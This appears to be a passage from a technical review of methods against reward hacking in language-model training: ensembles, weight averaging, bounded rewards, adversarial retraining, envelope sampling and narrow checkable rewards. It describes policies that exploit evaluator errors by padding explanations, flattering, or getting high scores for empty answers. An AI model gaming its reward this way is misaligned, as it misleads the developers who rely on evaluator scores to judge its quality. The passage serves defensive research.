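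A five-member ensemble also takes about five times as much compute as one reward model of the same size. A fair test would compare it with a single model that uses the same total compute, because larger reward models also withstand more optimisation. Developers can reduce the compute by sharing most of the network between members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share everything except their output layers, and others in which each member has a small set of extra trainable weights throughout the network. The second kind was more effective against reward hacking, perhaps because members that share less also have fewer errors in common.

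### Averaging weights and detecting unfamiliar outputs

In weight averaging, developers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their parameters into a single model, which avoids the extra computation of scoring with each one. *PIRA* (2025) credits this method with greater stability under distribution shift. Averaging should shrink features that only one fine-tuning run learned and preserve those common to all the runs.

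If the models differed only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights would give exactly the mean of their scores. The output that one model scores too high would then still score 1.1 and rank above the good answer. Deeper networks don't follow this rule exactly, but a merged model returns only one score, so it loses the disagreement that a minimum or variance rule needs. Weight averaging also works best when the models start from the same pretrained network, so it tends to preserve errors inherited from pretraining.

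*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict a single reward model's internal features on ordinary outputs from the base model. The predictions should be less accurate on unfamiliar outputs, so best-of-n selection can lower those outputs' scores. In tests on grade-school mathematics, this worked much better than the older technique of predicting the features of a random network.

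Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, so a penalty on unfamiliar outputs can lower the score of an original and correct solution. It would probably miss flattery and padding, which are common in ordinary outputs.

### Bounded rewards

Bounding the reward limits how much a policy can gain from an extreme score. One way to bound it is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, then pass the difference through σ, the logistic function used in the Bradley-Terry model. The subtraction matters because raw scores have no fixed zero.

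Suppose a good answer scores 3 points above the reference answer and an exploit scores 10 points above it. If both are equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective produces the exploit more than 10³⁰ times as often as the good answer. Bounding turns the scores into 0.953 and 0.99995, which makes the exploit only about 1.6 times as likely. However, bounding also weakens the incentive for real improvement. An excellent answer that scores 5 points above the reference would be only 1.5 times as likely as the good one.

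Bounding the reward keeps the outputs in the same order, so best-of-n still selects the same one. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation restores much of the difference between rewards that bounding removed. A policy can also exploit errors below the upper limit. The rewards for explaining access rules had a maximum of 1, and the policy still learned to pad its explanations.

### Training on the evaluator's failures

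In adversarial training, developers search for bad outputs that a reward model scores highly, often by training a policy to produce them. They then add those outputs to the comparison data as rejected answers and retrain the reward model.

Examples of real failures seem especially valuable for retraining evaluators. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge on empty answers, and it almost stopped accepting them. In captioning, an evaluator learned more from captioners' actual failures than from random corruptions. Both repairs covered a known kind of failure, and a new policy may produce a different kind.

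The search also needs a way to recognise a bad output. Looking for outputs on which two reward models disagree can find the output in the earlier example that only one model overrates, but not the one that both overrate because of a shared error. People can recognise some of the shared errors, but checking every candidate takes a lot of work.

### Choosing which outputs to relabel

Fresh human labels help most when they cover the outputs that the evaluator misjudges, but samples taken from the model before training rarely include those outputs. If the evaluator overrates a fault that appears in 0.1% of the model's outputs before training, 500 labelled samples have a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Training on the evaluator's scores could still make the fault common.

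The usual remedy is to label the current policy's outputs, refit the evaluator and continue, which requires new labels and more training in every round. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose to choose one batch more carefully:

1. Train a policy on the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample its outputs, keeping less probable ones more often.
3. Have experts label the sample.
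4. Correct the judge, for instance by rewriting its rubric.
5. Return to the original model and train it on the corrected judge.

They call this envelope sampling and show that the sample gives the best worst-case coverage of the policies training might produce, provided the true reward and the corrected judge are both close to the original judge. They acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this assumption.

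A simplified case shows how much the choice of outputs to label can matter. Suppose the judge overrates 1,000 bad outputs that together make up 0.1% of the original model's output, and each label corrects only the output it applies to. The bounds imply that about 20,000 labels on envelope samples are enough to correct every error with 95% confidence. But even 1.8 million labels on the original model's outputs would leave errors that strong optimisation could exploit. Real judges should need far fewer labels, since learning that one padded answer is bad helps a judge recognise others.

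The second step probably changes little for long texts, because any given page is very improbable and the paper's formula gives nearly the same weight to all very improbable outputs. The method then amounts to labelling what a policy writes after it has learned to exploit the judge, which is simple and sensible.

In experiments on clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but using samples from the original model did not. One batch of envelope samples can reveal only the faults that appeared in the first training run, and training with the corrected judge may expose more.

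*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tries to keep a reward model up to date by giving it information from the policy's internal states during training. This may help the reward model recognise changes in the policy's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether people would approve of them, so fresh labels are still needed if the original ones were wrong.

### Repairing an evaluator or narrowing the question

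Developers can also replace a broad evaluator with narrower questions that have checkable answers, as CapRL did for captions. In the work on access rules, checking only whether the decision was correct produced no errors, but it did not measure the explanation. Nearly every output received full marks, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

In another of Arunkumar and colleagues' rewards, a language model only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program compared them with the features that mattered. Training on this reward did about as well as training on the exact score. The program penalised both missing and unnecessary features, so the policy could not raise its reward by citing extra features. This was possible because every correct reason was known, which is rarely true of an essay or a conversation.

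Lists of narrow questions have gaps too, but a person can find many of them by reading the list. Wang and colleagues warn that checks on final answers also leave the reasoning unmeasured. Adding questions reduces such gaps, but nobody can write a question for every way a reply might be tactless or dull.

A broad evaluator can respond to tactlessness without a specific question about it. People can repair the errors they find in the evaluator, but they can't list the ones that remain. Narrow questions are therefore better when a few facts determine whether an output is good, while a repaired broad evaluator is more useful when quality depends on an overall impression.

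Each check that developers add to the reward becomes less useful as a test. If training penalises long outputs, for example, a normal average length no longer shows that the policy has stopped padding, because it may have learned to put less information in the same space. Developers need to keep some checks, including human comparisons, out of training. They also need to avoid using those checks too often to choose between training runs, because repeated selection can exploit them too.
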